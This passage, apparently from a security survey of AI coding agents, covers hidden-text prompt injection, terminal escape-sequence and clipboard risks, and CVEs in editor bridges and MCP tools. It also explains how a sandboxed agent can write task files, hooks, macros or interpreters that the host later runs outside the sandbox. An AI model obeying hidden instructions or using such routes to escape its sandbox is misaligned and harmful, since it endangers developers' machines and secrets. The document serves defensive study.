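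Rashidi also repeated the tests with three Python libraries for building MCP servers, and all 32 outcomes (four for each of eight techniques) were the same. This adds little, since any library that passes the text along unchanged would give the same outcomes. The finding about re-approval is stronger because it follows from what the protocol requires of clients.

A model that receives invisible text may not obey it. A model reads white text as ordinary text, but it has to recognise and decode a sentence written in TAG characters. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured how often models do this, using 30 trivia questions that each contained an invisible instruction to give a different answer. Graves encoded the instructions in TAG characters or zero-width characters and collected 8,308 answers from five OpenAI and Anthropic models.

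Models that could not run code and received no hint about the hidden instructions followed them in at most 1.1% of cases. When they could run code but had no hint, the rate was between 0 and 11%. When they had both code execution and a hint, some models nearly always complied. Claude Opus 4 followed the TAG-encoded instructions every time, because it could write a short program to decode them. GPT-5.2 almost never followed TAG-encoded instructions but followed about 70% of those in the other encoding.

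Coding agents can run code by design, so an attacker's main remaining obstacle is supplying the hint. Graves points out that an attacker who controls a tool's description could put the hint there. But a user who read the description would see a hint written in ordinary text, so the attack would be less well hidden. Newer models have since replaced the ones Graves tested, and they may be better at noticing hidden text or at refusing to follow it.

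### What filtering costs

The crudest defence is to strip control characters from outside text before printing it. Text hidden by colouring it white then becomes readable, and lines that would have been overwritten stay on the screen. But the developer also loses coloured test reports, working progress bars and clickable links, and full-screen programs become unusable.

Stripping also has to cover more than the escape character. Trail of Bits suggests replacing that character as the simplest approach, reasoning that every sequence modern terminals recognise begins with it. But Rehberger's tests included text hidden with the backspace character, which such a filter would let through. In October 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's JSON output, the format that other programs read, so that the delete character, a further group of control characters and Unicode's formatting characters appear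 as visible codes.

The filter has to remove invisible Unicode from what the model receives, since removing it only from the display changes nothing for the user. Graves warns against deleting every zero-width character, because Indic scripts and many emoji need some of them, and recommends targeting the specific patterns that hidden messages use. Deleting all TAG characters does less damage, although it breaks the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales.

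Another approach is to show control characters instead of removing them. Rehberger published functions that print each one as a caret followed by an ordinary character, and recommended making this the default, with an option to turn it off. The user can then see that the text contained something odd, which stripping would have concealed. The drawback is that codes clutter a coloured test report and make up nearly all the output of a full-screen program.

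That drawback hardly matters in an approval prompt, because a tool's title or description doesn't need colour. Rashidi proposes that approval views show a placeholder for every character the font cannot display, or reject text that contains such characters.

*We built the security layer MCP always needed* describes mcp-context-protector, a Trail of Bits program that relays messages between an agent and an MCP server. The program makes escape characters visible by replacing each one with the letters "ESC". It does this automatically when the user reviews a server's configuration, but the user has to turn the feature on for ordinary use. Because mcp-context-protector replaces the characters before the agent program receives the message, the user and the model get the same altered text.

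The tool also addresses the lack of re-approval that Rashidi later described. It blocks a new server until the user has reviewed its instructions and tool descriptions, and blocks any tool whose description later changes. Trail of Bits concedes that users may stop reading carefully if a server changes often, and suggests that organisations with such servers have security engineers do the reviews. The tool handles only MCP traffic, so escape sequences from a test runner or from the model itself never pass through it.

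A compromise is to allow a safe subset of escape sequences, for example colours but not cursor movement, links or requests to the terminal. Test reports keep their colours, though progress bars and full-screen programs still break. But the main Trail of Bits demonstration used only colour, so a filter would also have to reject colours that make text unreadable. That is difficult when the agent program does not know the background colour of the user's terminal.

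None of these filters can simply sit between the agent program and the terminal, because the agent program needs escape sequences for its own interface. Claude Code uses them for its full-screen mode, for clickable links and, since October 2026, to signal to some terminals whether it is working or waiting for the user. An agent program's developers therefore have to clean each piece of outside text before they insert it into the display, as OpenClaw now does with tool titles. File names, error messages, tool descriptions and skill names all arrive by different routes, and any route the developers overlook can still carry escape sequences to the terminal.

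Full-screen programs can keep working if the agent program gives them a simulated terminal, which applies their escape sequences to a private copy of the screen. The agent program then draws the resulting text in its own window. It can send the same text to the model, so that neither the user nor the model sees a sentence that has been overwritten. However, the model also loses useful output that a program has overwritten or erased. Colour still needs separate handling, because white text on a white background remains in the private copy, so the model can read it but the user cannot.

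## The clipboard as a path between sandbox, host and user

A program can use an escape sequence to request that a terminal put text on the clipboard. All the programs in a user's desktop session share that clipboard, including the browser, the password manager, the editor and the terminal.

A program that can read the clipboard may find a password or access key that the user recently copied. A program that can write to the clipboard can plant a command that the user may later paste into an unsandboxed shell, thinking it is something else. The command can then run outside the sandbox with the user's permissions.

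### Clipboard utilities and Claude Code's own copy command

On Linux, programs usually reach the clipboard through the display server, the program that draws their windows. On macOS, they contact a system service. Command-line utilities, such as pbcopy on macOS and xclip or wl-copy on Linux, use these connections to place text from another command on the clipboard. If a sandbox blocks the connection, the utilities stop working.

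Suppose the developer in the earlier example asks Claude to put the corrected function on the clipboard, and Claude sends the text to pbcopy in a shell command. Anthropic warns that pbcopy, xclip and wl-copy can fail to reach the clipboard from inside Claude Code's sandbox. This warning is troubleshooting advice about a possible failure, so it doesn't guarantee that sandboxed commands are cut off from the clipboard.

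Adding the clipboard utility to Claude Code's list of commands that run outside the sandbox is not enough on its own when Claude pipes text to it, because every command in the line has to match the list. If they all matched, the whole line would run with the developer's full access to files and the network, which is a lot of access to grant just to copy a function.

Anthropic instead recommends that the user ask Claude to print the text in its response and then run /copy, which has the agent program copy the last response or a selected code block to the clipboard. Anthropic's *Fullscreen rendering* shows that in a local session the agent program uses the same kind of utility that can fail in the sandbox, including pbcopy on macOS. The utility works in this case because the agent program runs outside the per-command sandbox.

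The user can copy Claude's output with /copy, so sandboxed commands don't need clipboard access for this purpose. The user decides when to copy, and the text comes from a response on the screen rather than from a test runner or helper script. But if a prompt injection has influenced the response, the user can still copy and paste a harmful command from it.

Claude Code's full-screen mode also copies selected text as soon as the user releases the mouse button, unless they turn this off. On Linux, it also writes the text to the primary selection, a second clipboard that a middle click pastes. The terminal program kitty has a similar feature, but it is off by default. According to the comments in a user's copy of kitty's configuration file on GitDab, the feature is a security risk because all programs can read the clipboard. After each copy, Claude Code at least notifies the user that the clipboard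 has changed and shows which method it used.

On Linux, the wrapper ai-jail gives sandboxed programs access to the display by default. To do so, it exposes the folder where programs in the user's login session keep their sockets. Its documentation lists the possible exposure of host sockets among the gaps left open because the default mode favours usability. Users can turn display access off, and lockdown mode always turns it off.

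The two designs differ partly because ai-jail runs the whole agent inside the sandbox, including its copy command. Without display access, that command can't use the host's clipboard utilities, so it has to go through the terminal.

### Clipboard access through the terminal

OSC 52 is the escape sequence for clipboard access. A program prints the sequence with some encoded text, and the terminal puts the decoded text on the clipboard. A program can also request the clipboard's contents, which terminals that support this send back as input through the pseudo-terminal.

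OSC 52 is useful for remote work. zonca.dev's *Fixing Clipboard Issues with Opencode in Byobu/Tmux over SSH on Chromebook* (2026) describes running OpenCode, another coding agent, on a server. wl-copy is installed there but fails because the server has no display, and the clipboard the user wants is on the Chromebook anyway. OSC 52 solves this because the copy request reaches the Chromebook with the rest of the terminal output.

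Claude Code falls back to OSC 52 over SSH. Codex uses only OSC 52 over SSH because the native clipboard belongs to the remote machine, according to a comment in its source code (mirrored in git.halfakop.ru's *clipboard copy*). xAI's coding agent, Grok, also uses OSC 52 for containers, according to xAI's *Terminal support*.

OSC 52 is hard for a sandbox to control because the request is ordinary output. Unless the agent program filters out the request, the result depends on the terminal.

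Terminal developers disagree about the safest default. The settings for kitty, Ghostty and Alacritty are in their documentation. Those for Konsole, the KDE desktop's terminal, are in a bug report by sergeyprotserovca (2025), *Please make OSC52 support configurable and opt-in*. Debian's *902_windowops.diff* sets them for Debian's version of xterm, and xAI describes the two macOS terminals.

| Terminal | Writing the clipboard | Reading the clipboard |
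|---|---|---|
| kitty | Allowed | Asks the user |
| Ghostty | Allowed | Asks the user |
| Alacritty | Allowed | Off |
| Konsole 25.08.3 | Allowed, with no setting to change it | Off |
| iTerm2 | Off until the user enables clipboard access | Off until the user enables clipboard access |
| Apple's Terminal | Not supported | Not supported |
| xterm on Debian | Off | Off |

None of these terminals lets a program read the clipboard by default without asking the user. kitty's documentation warns that if the user turns off this prompt, even programs on a remote server can read the clipboard over SSH. Alacritty used to allow reading by default, according to its changelog. terminfo.dev's *OSC 52 clipboard read* (2026) found that 6 of 12 terminals supported reading in automated tests, fewer than supported writing.

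Four of the seven allow clipboard writes without prompting the user, which is convenient for anyone who copies text from a remote editor. In a bug report, sergeyprotserovca argues that this is also a risk. When a user is connected to an untrusted machine and copies something harmless, a program on that machine may replace it before the user pastes. sergeyprotserovca asks Konsole's developers to make writing optional and off by default.

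xterm's developers made nearly the opposite choice to kitty's and Ghostty's. The default that Debian replaced blocked writing to the clipboard but did not list reading among the blocked operations. After a discussion with its security team, Debian blocked both. For a coding agent, blocking reads matters more, because a successful read can expose a secret without any further action by the user. Allowing writes is easier to defend, but it relies on the user checking what they paste.

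Coding agents can also lead users to loosen these settings. Claude Code's terminal setup command enables clipboard access in iTerm2 so that copying works over SSH, but iTerm2's manual describes the setting as applying to programs running in iTerm2 generally. tmux blocks clipboard requests from the programs inside it by default, and xAI's troubleshooting advice is to allow them. Both changes also let other programs in the same terminal write to the clipboard.

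There is little public evidence of actual clipboard misuse through coding agents. The clipboard test in the Embrace The Red post used Rehberger's own unsandboxed demonstration program, and the post gives no CVE for a coding agent. It does show why the terminal's handling of pasted text matters, because most of the terminals Rehberger tried removed the final line break but some kept it.

### What bracketed paste protects against

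An ordinary shell treats a line break in pasted text as the user pressing Enter, so it can run a command before the user has had a chance to read it. Removing only the final line break stops a single-line command from running at once, but earlier line breaks in a longer text can still trigger the commands before them.

Bracketed paste is a more general solution. The terminal puts a marker before and after pasted text, so the program receiving it can tell it from typed input. A shell that supports this can place the whole text on the command line, line breaks included, and wait for the user to press Enter. A user who meant to paste a file name but sees three lines of commands can then delete them.

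According to Ghostty's documentation, the running program has to turn on bracketed paste, so a user may be protected in the shell but not in the next program they start. For such cases, Ghostty also asks for confirmation before pasting text that looks unsafe, such as text with line breaks. By default, it treats bracketed pastes as safe and doesn't ask about them. Users can change this, but they would then have to confirm many ordinary pastes.

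Bracketed paste prevents accidental execution, but it doesn't check what the pasted text does. A user who presses Enter without reading the text still runs the command. Bracketed paste also doesn't help when the user pastes into a script or a settings file in a graphical editor. The danger there comes when another program later runs or loads the file.

### Clipboards shared with virtual machines and remote desktops

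A developer may run an agent in a virtual machine for stronger isolation, then connect its clipboard to the host's so that copying and pasting between them still work. Remote-desktop software also offers clipboard sharing. Software on each side keeps the two clipboards synchronised, so the supposedly isolated machine can read text the user copied elsewhere.

Windows uses the Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP) to display and control another computer. According to Microsoft, when the clipboard changes on either computer, that computer notifies the other, which can then request the contents. A malicious server can therefore learn that the user has copied something and read it. It can also announce a change that never happened and replace the contents of the user's clipboard without the user noticing. Baril (2019) points out in *He Said She Said Poisoned RDP Offense And Defense* that the server also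 receives any passwords the user copies, and calls this a feature of the synchronised clipboard.

The research behind that talk began with more serious flaws in several RDP programs, which Eyal Itkin of the security company Check Point published in *Reverse RDP Attack* in February 2019. Itkin had found ways for the computer being controlled to attack the user connecting to it. Security staff normally worry about the reverse, someone using RDP to break into the controlled computer.

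When a user copied files from the remote computer and pasted them locally, Microsoft's own program did not properly check the file paths that the remote computer supplied. A malicious server could therefore place files outside the folder the user had chosen, which could let it run code on the user's computer. At first, Microsoft did not fix the flaw or give it a CVE number.

Readers then asked Itkin about Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running virtual machines, and it was also affected. Hyper-V's enhanced sessions use RDP and share the clipboard by default, so Itkin could use the flaw to escape from a virtual machine to the host. After Itkin reported this, Microsoft reopened the case, assigned it CVE-2019-0887 and released a fix in July 2019 that checked the paths of incoming files. Microsoft had seen no attackers using the flaw.

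The fix was incomplete because its check interpreted file paths slightly differently from the Windows functions that create files, so some forbidden paths still passed. Microsoft corrected this in February 2020 as CVE-2020-0655, but *Reverse RDP* (2020) reported that the correction covered only the RDP program. The general Windows function behind the faulty check was still unchanged that May, and Microsoft's documentation still recommended it to other developers.

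Microsoft also found these attacks hard to detect, because the user starts both the connection and the paste, and neither looks unusual. It added a rule to its security software that raises an alert if several files pasted within a short time end up in different folders.

These flaws concerned where pasted files could go, and fixing them did not stop the two clipboards from sharing text. A developer who wants to isolate an agent in a virtual machine still has to consider the clipboard setting, even on a fully updated system. Turning sharing off makes it harder for the developer to copy in either direction. If the developer also works in the virtual machine through a terminal on the host, OSC 52 remains available, depending on that terminal's settings.

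## Local connections between agents and code editors

Claude Code can connect to a code editor through an editor bridge, a local connection over which the two programs exchange files, selections and requests. This is faster than copying and pasting code between the terminal and the editor. The editor's end of the bridge runs on the host with the developer's access rights. In 2025, this end was found to accept requests from any web page the developer visited.

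### What the agent gets from the editor

In the earlier example, the developer asked Claude Code to fix a failing test. An agent that sees only the project's files has to work out which code the developer means. If the developer has selected a function in the editor, the bridge can send the agent that selection and the list of open files. It can also send error messages that the language server has already produced, which may save the agent a test run. The agent can send a proposed edit back to the editor, which displays it beside the old version, where it is easier to review than in a terminal.

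An editor with a built-in agent can handle all this internally. A terminal agent and an editor are harder to connect because they are separate programs, which the developer may have started hours apart. In MCP's simplest arrangement, the client starts the server and exchanges messages with it through the server's standard input and output. Outside programs have no address to connect to, so the server has little need to check what is connecting to it. But Claude Code cannot start an editor that is already running, so the editor has to listen at an address that the agent can find.

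Anthropic solved this with an editor extension that is itself an MCP server. According to Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025), the extension listens on localhost, the address a computer uses for itself, and Claude Code connects to it as a client. The port number, which identifies a service at that address, varies. The two programs communicate over WebSocket, a protocol that keeps a connection open so either side can send a message at any time. WebSocket is not among the connection types in the MCP specification, but it suits an editor that must report each new selection as the developer makes it.

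The extension offers the editor's abilities as MCP tools. A connected client can ask for the list of tools and then call them.

### CVE-2025-52882: a bridge without authentication

Before June 2025, the extension did not check who was connecting, so a web page the developer visited could reach the bridge and call its tools as if it were Claude Code. OSV's *GHSA-9f65-56v6-gxw7* (2025), which reproduces Anthropic's advisory, shows that the consequences depended on the editor.

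| | VS Code and its relatives, such as Cursor, Windsurf and VSCodium | JetBrains editors, such as IntelliJ, PyCharm and Android Studio |
|---|---|---|
| Affected versions of the extension | 0.2.116 to 1.0.23 | 0.1.1 to 0.1.8 (beta) |
| First fixed version | 1.0.24 | 0.1.9 |
| What an attacker could read | Any file, the list of open files, selections, error messages | The list of open files, selections, syntax errors |
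| Whether an attacker could run code | Only if the user had a Jupyter notebook open and accepted a malicious prompt | The advisory lists no way to do so |

A Jupyter notebook mixes text with code the editor can run, and one of the bridge's tools ran such code. Datadog calls the flaw critical and writes that an attack needed no user interaction beyond visiting a website. That is accurate for reading files in VS Code, but running code also required an open notebook and the user's consent to a prompt. Reading files was serious by itself because a developer's disk usually holds access keys. Datadog's demonstration read only a file that the researchers had prepared, and the company did not publish the demonstration's code.

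The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, based on an attack over the network that needs no account on the machine and only passive involvement from the user, such as opening a page. The ratings for possible harm to secrets and to data integrity are both high. The integrity rating presumably reflects the notebook case, because the advisory describes no other way to change anything.

Anthropic released the fix on 13 June 2025 and the advisory on 23 June, which gave automatic updates ten days to reach users before the flaw became public. The entry in the public CVE catalogue followed on 24 June, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-52882* (2025). Claude Code updates itself and its extensions when the user launches it, but an editor that is already open keeps running the old extension until the user restarts it. Anthropic also removed the vulnerable versions from the extension stores.

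The advisory's text covers the JetBrains plugin, but its machine-readable list names only the main Claude Code package, with the version numbers that apply to VS Code. An automated scanner that relies on this list could miss an outdated JetBrains plugin.

### Why localhost and a changing port did not help

A server that listens only on localhost can't be reached from other machines, so developers have often treated it as private. But the user's browser runs on the same machine, and it runs code from every website the user visits. Connections from the browser to the extension came from localhost, just like connections from Claude Code.

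Browsers' same-origin policy normally prevents a page from one site from reading a response from another, but it does not restrict WebSocket connections. For these, the browser sends the server the name of the site the page came from, and the server has to reject sites it does not want. The extension did not check this, and the advisory classifies the flaw partly as missing origin validation.

The changing port only inconvenienced an attacker. There are only about 65,000 port numbers, and Datadog points out that a script on a page could search through them. Browsers did not warn users about these connections at the time.

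The fixed extension requires a secret token, which it stores in a lock file on the developer's disk. Claude Code reads the token from the file and presents it when connecting, and the extension verifies it. A web page cannot read files on the disk, so it cannot get the token even if it finds the right port. Datadog identified the change by comparing the packages published before and after the fix, because Anthropic does not make the patch's source code easy to obtain.

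Anthropic could have had the extension check the site's name, or origin, instead of requiring a token. That would have kept out web pages, because the browser supplies the origin and the page cannot change it. Other programs can claim any origin, so a token gives broader protection. But the token proves only that the caller can read a particular file, not that the caller is Claude Code. The change that Datadog describes limits only who can connect, so a client with the token still gets the whole set of tools.

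CVE-2025-52882 differs from most flaws in agent sandboxes because it let an outside attacker, a website, act through the editor. Neither the advisory nor Datadog describes a sandboxed process using the bridge to get out. The agent did not have to read hostile text or do anything wrong. The flaw is still relevant to sandboxing because Anthropic built the bridge so that one particular program could act through the editor, but the bridge gave the same powers to any caller. A sandbox around Claude Code would not have prevented this, since the browser and the editor were both outside it.

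### MCP Inspector: the same omission with more power behind it

On the day Anthropic fixed the editor extensions, it also fixed a more dangerous flaw in MCP Inspector, a tool for testing and debugging MCP servers. The developer uses the Inspector's client in a browser, and a proxy on the developer's machine connects the client to the server being tested. The proxy can start programs because it has to launch local MCP servers.

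Versions of Anthropic's MCP Inspector below 0.14.1 had no authentication between the client and the proxy, so anyone who could send the proxy a request could run code on the machine (OSV, *CVE-2025-49596*, 2025). Oligo Security (Lumelsky, *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, 2025) and Tenable both reported that a visit to a malicious website was enough for an attacker to run code this way. Tenable, which said it had helped discover the flaw, reported that the tool was downloaded more than 38,000 times a week.

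The Inspector flaw scores 9.4, against 8.8 for the editor extensions. The two assessments agree on most points, including the user's passive role, but the Inspector scores higher because the attack needed no special conditions and could also make the machine or connected systems unavailable. Neither server authenticated its callers, but the Inspector's proxy could start programs, while the extensions' bridge was mostly limited to reading.

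Oligo's report also mentions DNS rebinding, in which an attacker switches a website's domain name to point to the user's own machine, so the browser treats a server there as part of the attacker's site. The same-origin policy then no longer separates the two, so a local server that uses ordinary web requests instead of WebSocket also needs its own checks.

Datadog dates the first report of the Inspector flaw to 26 March 2025, eleven weeks before the fix. According to SME Channels' *Tenable Research Red Flags Critical AI Tool Vulnerability That Requires Immediate Attention*, version 0.14.1 enforces authentication and binds the Inspector's services to localhost. Listening only on localhost is worth doing because it keeps other machines out, but it cannot replace authentication.

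Even with authentication, an attacker could still reach the proxy. In September 2025, the GitLab Advisory Database (2025) described a flaw in how the Inspector displayed a web address sent by a remote MCP server. If a developer connected the Inspector to an untrusted server, the server could run its own script inside the Inspector's page and then use the proxy to run commands. Checking that requests come from the Inspector's page does little to stop this, because the hostile script is already running in that page. Version 0.16.6 fixed the flaw by handling and validating such addresses more strictly.

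On 5 November 2026, Pillar Security published *Inspecting the Inspector*, a further report by Eilon Cohen of remote code execution in the tool. Developers should therefore not assume that version 0.16.6 is enough, and should check the project's current advisories before using the Inspector with a server they do not control.

### Similar flaws in other local servers

MCPJam Inspector, a separate project with a similar purpose, listened by default on every network address of the machine, a mistake that version 0.14.1 had corrected in Anthropic's tool. The GitLab Advisory Database describes this flaw, CVE-2026-23744, as more severe than CVE-2025-49596 because an attacker could send a request from another machine without luring the user to a website. The request could make MCPJam install an MCP server and so run the attacker's code. Averlon's *CVE-2026-23744* gives a severity score of 9.8 and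 lists 1.4.3 as the fixed version.

A local server can also wrongly treat a remote request as local. Clawdbot, the agent now called OpenClaw, had a gateway that other programs used to control it over WebSocket. Fogel and Cohen (2026), in *Caught in the Wild*, report that until late January 2026 the gateway had authentication off by default. It also treated every connection through a reverse proxy, a server that forwards requests from elsewhere, as coming from localhost, because the proxy's address was local even when the person making the request was not.

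Fogel and Cohen set up a decoy that imitated this gateway on the internet. The first probes arrived within minutes, and within hours attackers were sending requests written for the gateway's protocol. This is evidence of real attackers, which is missing from the accounts of the Claude Code and Inspector flaws. However, it applies only to gateways exposed to the internet, which are much easier to find than an editor extension on a laptop.

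Some local servers give access to an AI assistant's stored notes rather than to files or programs. Pluto Security reported two flaws in mcp-memory-service, which stores an assistant's long-term notes. A single malicious link could let a website read, rewrite or delete the notes. If an agent later relies on rewritten notes, the attacker can influence its work without connecting to it.

The inspector in mcp-use, another set of MCP tools, would forward a request to any address the caller named. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81091* (2026) explains that this included addresses that only the machine running the inspector could reach, and that the caller could read the replies. Such forwarding undermines the protection that other services on the machine get from listening only on localhost, because the forwarded requests look local to them.

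### When the editor is local and the agent is remote

In remote development, the developer uses an editor on a laptop while the project's files are on a server or in a container. In VS Code, a component on the remote side handles files and terminals and runs most extensions that work on code. The editor's window and extensions that only affect its appearance run on the laptop.

If a developer starts Claude Code from the editor's built-in terminal in a remote session, the agent runs on the remote machine. An editor bridge would normally run there too, and both programs would use that machine's localhost. The developer's laptop has a separate localhost, but VS Code can forward ports between the two machines so that a test website on the server opens in the laptop's browser. A localhost address may then lead to a program on another machine.

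Running the agent on a remote server can protect the laptop well against ordinary mistakes. A command that deletes the wrong folder deletes it on the server, and passwords stored only on the laptop are not on the disk the agent can read. But the editor on the laptop still exchanges requests with its remote component throughout the session.

Microsoft does not present its Remote-SSH extension, which connects VS Code to a server, as a security boundary. In its notes on the extension, Microsoft tells users to connect only to machines that they trust and that belong to someone they trust, and warns that a compromised remote machine could use the connection to run code on the local one. This risk is part of the design, so there is no fixed version to install. The advice is hard to follow for developers who put an agent on a separate machine because they do not fully trust what will run there.

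Microsoft's warning does not show that any agent has crossed back to a laptop this way. A recent flaw in the coding agent OpenCode shows how a remote service can run code locally, though no editor was involved. *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Pillar Security found a malicious MCP server could run code on a developer's machine while OpenCode was signing in to it. The flaw affected versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32 on Windows and in WSL.

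Signing in to a remote service usually involves opening a web page at an address the service supplies. OpenCode opened this address with a third-party library. On Windows, the library passed the address to PowerShell, a command shell, without quoting it properly, so PowerShell could treat part of the address as a command. OpenCode's developers added a check on the type of address in version 1.18.33, but Pillar's researchers consider the accompanying update to the library the crucial change, because an ordinary-looking web address could pass the check and still cause harm. They advise developers not to send untrusted addresses through a shell at all. An earlier flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects local agents to remote MCP servers, also involved a sign-in address from an untrusted server. Datadog's list of MCP flaws from 2025 includes it as CVE-2025-6514, with a score of 9.6.

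Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, told Pillar that malicious MCP servers were "outside their threat model". Anomaly released the fix on 28 September 2026, about a month after Pillar's report, without a CVE or an advisory. Pillar published its findings on 19 October and rated the flaw 9.8. It warned that vulnerability scanners would not flag the affected versions, so organisations might not know they had to update.

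Anomaly's position has some merit, because users choose which servers to connect to and a hostile server can already send the model misleading text. Microsoft also lets users decide which remote machines to trust, but it tells them beforehand that this trust extends to code running on their own computer. Someone who connects OpenCode to a remote bug tracker has agreed to exchange data with it, but has no reason to expect that signing in could let the bug tracker run programs on their laptop.

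## Project files that editors, extensions and language servers execute

A coding agent can affect an editor without a bridge because both programs use the same project folder. Some project files contain code that the editor or one of its helpers runs automatically, and others name a program to run. When a sandboxed agent writes such a file and a program on the host acts on it, the failure is in the layer Cohen and colleagues call host trust.

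### How a permitted write starts a program on the host

Suppose the project in the earlier example has a task file, where the team keeps commands such as the one that starts a test server. The agent may have a good reason to edit this file, such as a fix that changed how the server starts. The kernel allows the write because the file is in the workspace. Later, the editor reads the file and runs a command from it. The kernel allows that too, because the editor does not run in a sandbox. Each decision is correct on its own, and the file does not record who wrote it.

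A command can run hours after the agent writes it to a project file. The agent may finish in the morning and the developer may reopen the folder after lunch, when the sandboxed process no longer exists. A security tool that monitors only the agent would miss the command running.

Cohen and colleagues point out that software projects have long included instructions for building, testing and launching the software, and that developers assumed other people had written and reviewed those instructions. When an agent changes one of these files, the new version is immediately on the developer's own disk, and the editor's extensions or language servers may act on it before anyone has read it.

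The table lists the main kinds of file with published cases. Zed and Kiro are code editors with built-in agents, and Kiro is made by Amazon Web Services (AWS).

| Kind of file | Program that reads it | When | Protection in named products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust source code with macros | rust-analyzer, a language server | While it analyses the project | Zed: none |
| Rust build script | Rust's build tool, rust-analyzer | When the developer builds or runs the project, or while rust-analyzer analyses it | Zed: none outside the agent's own terminal |
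| Python interpreter stored in the project | Python extension | When it looks for interpreters | Cursor on macOS: flaw fixed in 3.1.2 |
| Editor task file | Editor | In some cases, when the folder opens | Claude Code: sandboxed commands cannot write it. Kiro: flaw fixed in 0.11. Antigravity: no patch reported as of July 2026 |
| Hook settings | Claude Code, Cursor | For example, when a session starts or the agent's turn ends | Claude Code: sandboxed commands cannot write them, with a gap closed in 2.1.2. Cursor: flaw fixed in 3.0.0 |
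| Git settings and hooks | Git, often started by the editor | When the editor scans the project or the developer commits | Claude Code: sandboxed commands cannot write them. Zed: the agent's terminal cannot write to the .git folder. Cursor: flaws fixed in 2.5 and 3.0.0 |

### Language servers and extensions

The files an agent is there to write are the hardest to protect. Rust has procedural macros, small programs that generate source code during compilation. The usual Rust language server, rust-analyzer, builds and runs a project's macros to find out what code they generate. Without this step, it would miss completions and report errors in correct code.

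When Zed introduced a sandbox for its built-in agent in August 2026, it acknowledged that a malicious agent could use the ordinary editing tools to add a macro to the project, and that rust-analyzer would then build and run the macro outside the sandbox. The sandbox has been on by default since version 1.14, but it covers only the agent's terminal and its tool for fetching web pages. It does not cover the editing tool, language servers, MCP servers, the terminal where the developer types, or agents from other vendors that connect to the editor.

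A Rust project can also contain a build script, which runs before the project is compiled. If the developer builds or runs the project in an ordinary terminal, any code the agent put in the script runs outside the sandbox. By default, rust-analyzer also runs build scripts while it analyses a project, so the code may run before the developer builds anything. Zed describes such cases as limits of sandboxing rather than flaws, so there is no patch to wait for.

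Forbidding writes to certain paths is little use here because macros are source code, which the agent has to edit to do its job. Developers can turn off macro support in rust-analyzer, but then they get missing completions and false errors.

Virtual environments create a similar problem in Python projects. A virtual environment holds a project's own Python interpreter and packages, and many developers keep it in the project folder. An editor's Python extension looks for these interpreters and runs them to identify them. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* (2026), an agent in Cursor's sandboxed mode on macOS could replace the interpreter in a virtual environment. Microsoft's Python extension then ran the replacement outside the sandbox, where it could change files beyond the workspace and launch applications.

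Cursor fixed the flaw, which has a severity score of 7.7, in version 3.1.2. SentinelOne, a security company, links the CVE to Cursor's advisory GHSA-p9g2-cr55-cw9c, the number Pillar's researchers gave for their finding. SentinelOne says that running tests, checking code style or debugging could also start the replaced interpreter. It advises security teams to watch for unexpected changes to the Python programs inside virtual environments.

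It is debatable which product was at fault. The extension behaved as it does in any editor, and Microsoft wrote it for developers who had set up the environment themselves. Cursor added an agent that could write to that environment while the extension was running. The CVE names Cursor, which seems right, because Cursor promised the sandbox. But making the whole virtual environment read-only would have been a disruptive remedy, because the agent has to install any new packages there.

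### Task files and hooks

AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) explains that before version 0.11, Kiro's file-writing tool did not sufficiently restrict access to files that can trigger execution. An attacker's instructions could make the agent write a task file, which openly contains commands, and the editor would run the task when the folder was opened. The weakness was in the agent's own file tool. Per-command sandboxes in products such as Claude Code and Zed do not cover such tools.

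Cohen and colleagues found a similar weakness in Google's Antigravity. Despite Antigravity's Secure Mode, the agent wrote a task file that the host later ran automatically. Google lowered the severity of this report and one other Antigravity report. According to Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI*, its reason for both was that an attacker would have to deceive the developer or get them to trust a malicious repository. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, citing the news site Neowin, reports that Google patched neither flaw.

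The attack needs some help from the developer, as Google says, but developers routinely open other people's repositories, and a sandbox exists largely to protect them when one is hostile. AWS responded to a comparable finding by publishing a CVE and a fix. That response is easier to defend, particularly as stopping an agent from quietly editing task files would hardly inconvenience most users.

Cursor could read hooks in Claude Code's format from a settings file in the workspace and run them. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026) describes how it did this without asking the user to approve them specifically. A hostile repository could supply the settings file, or the agent could create it, and the hook would run with the user's permissions whenever the agent finished a turn. Cursor fixed this in version 3.0.0.

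The hook flaw scores 8.5, higher than the Python flaw, because the assessors judged that it needed no special conditions. The hook also stayed in place after the turn in which the agent wrote the file.

Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to the same settings file because Anthropic knows that the file can start programs in Claude Code. The file has no effect in an editor that ignores Claude Code's settings. Once Cursor supported the format, the file could start programs there too, so Cursor also had to protect it. A vendor whose editor reads other companies' configuration files therefore has to keep up with what those companies allow in them.

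### IDEsaster: old editor features and new agents

The security researcher Ari Marzouk looked for this kind of problem across the market. The Hacker News (2025) reported in December that Marzouk had found about 30 flaws over six months, 24 of them with CVE numbers. Marzouk called them IDEsaster, after IDE, the abbreviation for integrated development environment, a code editor with tools for building and debugging. The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. Some of the flaws let an attacker run code, and others let data leak.

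Marzouk was most surprised that several methods worked against every AI editor tested. He said this was because vendors "effectively ignore the base software (IDE) in their threat model". They had examined what the agent could do, but considered the editor's own features safe because those had been there for years.

This fits the later cases well. Task files, automatic interpreter discovery and Git integration are all older than the agents, and each was tolerable when only the developer and trusted colleagues changed the project. This also explains why so many products had similar flaws. Many AI editors are built on VS Code or run inside it as extensions, so they inherit its features and the risks that come with them.

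The number of flaws is weaker evidence than their spread. Two products that fail in the same way can receive two CVEs for one design mistake. A CVE number shows only that somebody accepted a report as a vulnerability, not that an attacker ever exploited the flaw.

### Git metadata under another name

Git keeps a project's history in a folder called .git, along with settings and hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at certain moments, such as before a commit. Git hooks are separate from the hooks in Claude Code, but they pose the same problem. Editors run Git constantly to show which files have changed, so something in this folder can take effect without the developer typing a Git command.

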